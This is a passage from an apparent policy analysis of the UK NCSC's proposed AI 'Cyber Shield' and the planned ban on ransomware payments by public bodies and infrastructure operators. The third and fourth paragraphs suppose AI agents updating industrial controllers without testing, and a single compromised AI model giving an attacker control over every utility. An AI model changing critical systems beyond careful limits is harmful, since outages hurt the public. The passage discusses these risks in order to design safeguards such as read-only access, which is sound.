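For small operators, this could be worth more than advice. A water company with no security staff could benefit from the same scans as a national bank, and the cost of scanning one more network is small. The shield could also spread warnings, which Bono expects companies to underfund. That depends on companies being willing to share what they know. In ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ calls trusted sharing between government, operators and private industry the biggest challenge.

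Finding weaknesses will probably be easier than fixing them. An operator may need an outside contractor to install an update on an industrial controller and then test it with the rest of the plant. This is one reason so few of the devices in the Cambridge study were ever updated. An AI agent that updated a controller without such tests could cause an outage like those the update was meant to prevent. Blocking known malicious addresses, which the NCSC also wants to automate, carries much less risk.

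Nagaraj and Lee's argument also applies to the shield. A system with permission to change settings at every utility would be a very valuable target, especially for a state. If all its agents ran on one AI model, an attack that worked on one might work on all of them. The danger would be smaller if the shield used several models, had read-only access to most systems, and left changes to each operator.

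### Banning ransom payments

A ban on ransom payments targets what attackers gain from an attack rather than their chance of success. On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), describes the aim as making these sectors less attractive to criminals. The ban is not yet law, but the government plans to include it in a National Security Bill.

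A ban on ransoms would have to be very effective to make attacks unprofitable. In the earlier example, a successful break-in was worth $100,000 on average, because one victim in five paid $500,000. When breaking into an ordinary firm cost $50,000, a ban would have made attacks unprofitable if it cut the share of victims who paid to below 10%. At $500 per break-in, it would have to cut that share to below 0.1%. The real threshold is higher because the 0.1% figure leaves out the work of dealing with victims, but AI may reduce that work too. Gangs could also still sell the data they steal.

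The Home Office considered whether a ban would push attacks onto organisations that may still pay. It judged this risk low because ransomware attacks are opportunistic. But the same reasoning undermines the case for the ban. If gangs attack whichever networks they can enter, they won't avoid hospitals just because hospitals are banned from paying. RUSI's *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* records doubts on this point from a workshop of 38 participants, most of them senior people from industry. RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025) quotes Jamie MacColl, the RUSI researcher who thinks gangs are limited mainly by the work of dealing with victims, telling The Times that it would probably take a ban on all payments to make criminals take notice.

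Even when gangs break in opportunistically, a ban could still shift harm from one victim to another, because a gang that can deal with only a few victims has to choose among those it has already broken into. It might drop a school and spend its time on a manufacturer. The school would still have had a break-in but might avoid the worst of the disruption, and the manufacturer would be worse off.

A ban on ransom payments can steer a gang away from the organisations it covers only if the gang knows which they are. It can recognise a school or a council, but private infrastructure operators are harder to identify. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government will tell these operators they are covered but won't publish a list. A spokesperson didn't answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell who is covered.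 A hidden ban might work like LoJack, the hidden car tracker, if it lowered the expected ransom from every operator that looked as if it might be covered. But British organisations are probably less than a tenth of the world's ransomware victims, so most gangs could ignore the reduction.

Earlier bans on ransom payments give little guidance. North Carolina and then Florida banned payments by public bodies in 2022. StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat* reports that Florida's ban covers state agencies, counties and municipalities. It followed six-figure payments by several Florida cities. The Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from industry and government, contends that attacks did not fall in states with bans, K-12 Dive reports. Brett Callow, then at Emsisoft, replied that state bans were too limited to test the idea. Jen Ellis, a co-chair of the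 task force, also thought them too small to have a big impact on their own, according to Government Technology's *Banning ransomware payments brings new challenges*. Nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of attack rates in these states with rates elsewhere, so the lack of an obvious fall could mean that the bans failed or that attacks would have risen faster without them.

The Ransomware Task Force accepts that a ban on ransomware payments might eventually reduce crime. But in its *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (2024), its co-chairs argue that imposing one in current conditions would probably make the harm worse for victims and the wider economy, and propose steps that governments and companies should take first. A hospital that can neither pay nor restore its systems stays closed for longer. According to the RUSI workshop report, gangs could use an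 exemption for threats to life to insist that a victim is allowed to pay, or ought to. Without an exemption, ministers could have to choose between upholding the ban and saving patients' lives.

Participants also thought a ban must come with more help for poorly funded organisations. The government says £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses will support its policy. The UK Government (2026) announced the same amount in April for security improvements over three years, so it may not be new money. The organisations least able to recover under the ban also include schools and councils, which are not businesses. Good backups would help these organisations more than the ban would.

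The small firms that the ban leaves out have the opposite problem. A guest commentary published by RUSI gives the example of a local grocer who can't process card payments after an attack and is far less able to cope than an infrastructure operator. The government has dropped its earlier plan to review such victims' payments in advance. It will require medium and large organisations to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours, which should provide much better figures than exist now. The Home Office promised in 2025 to monitor whether the ban displaces attacks, but small businesses won't have to report, so the new figures may miss a shift towards them.
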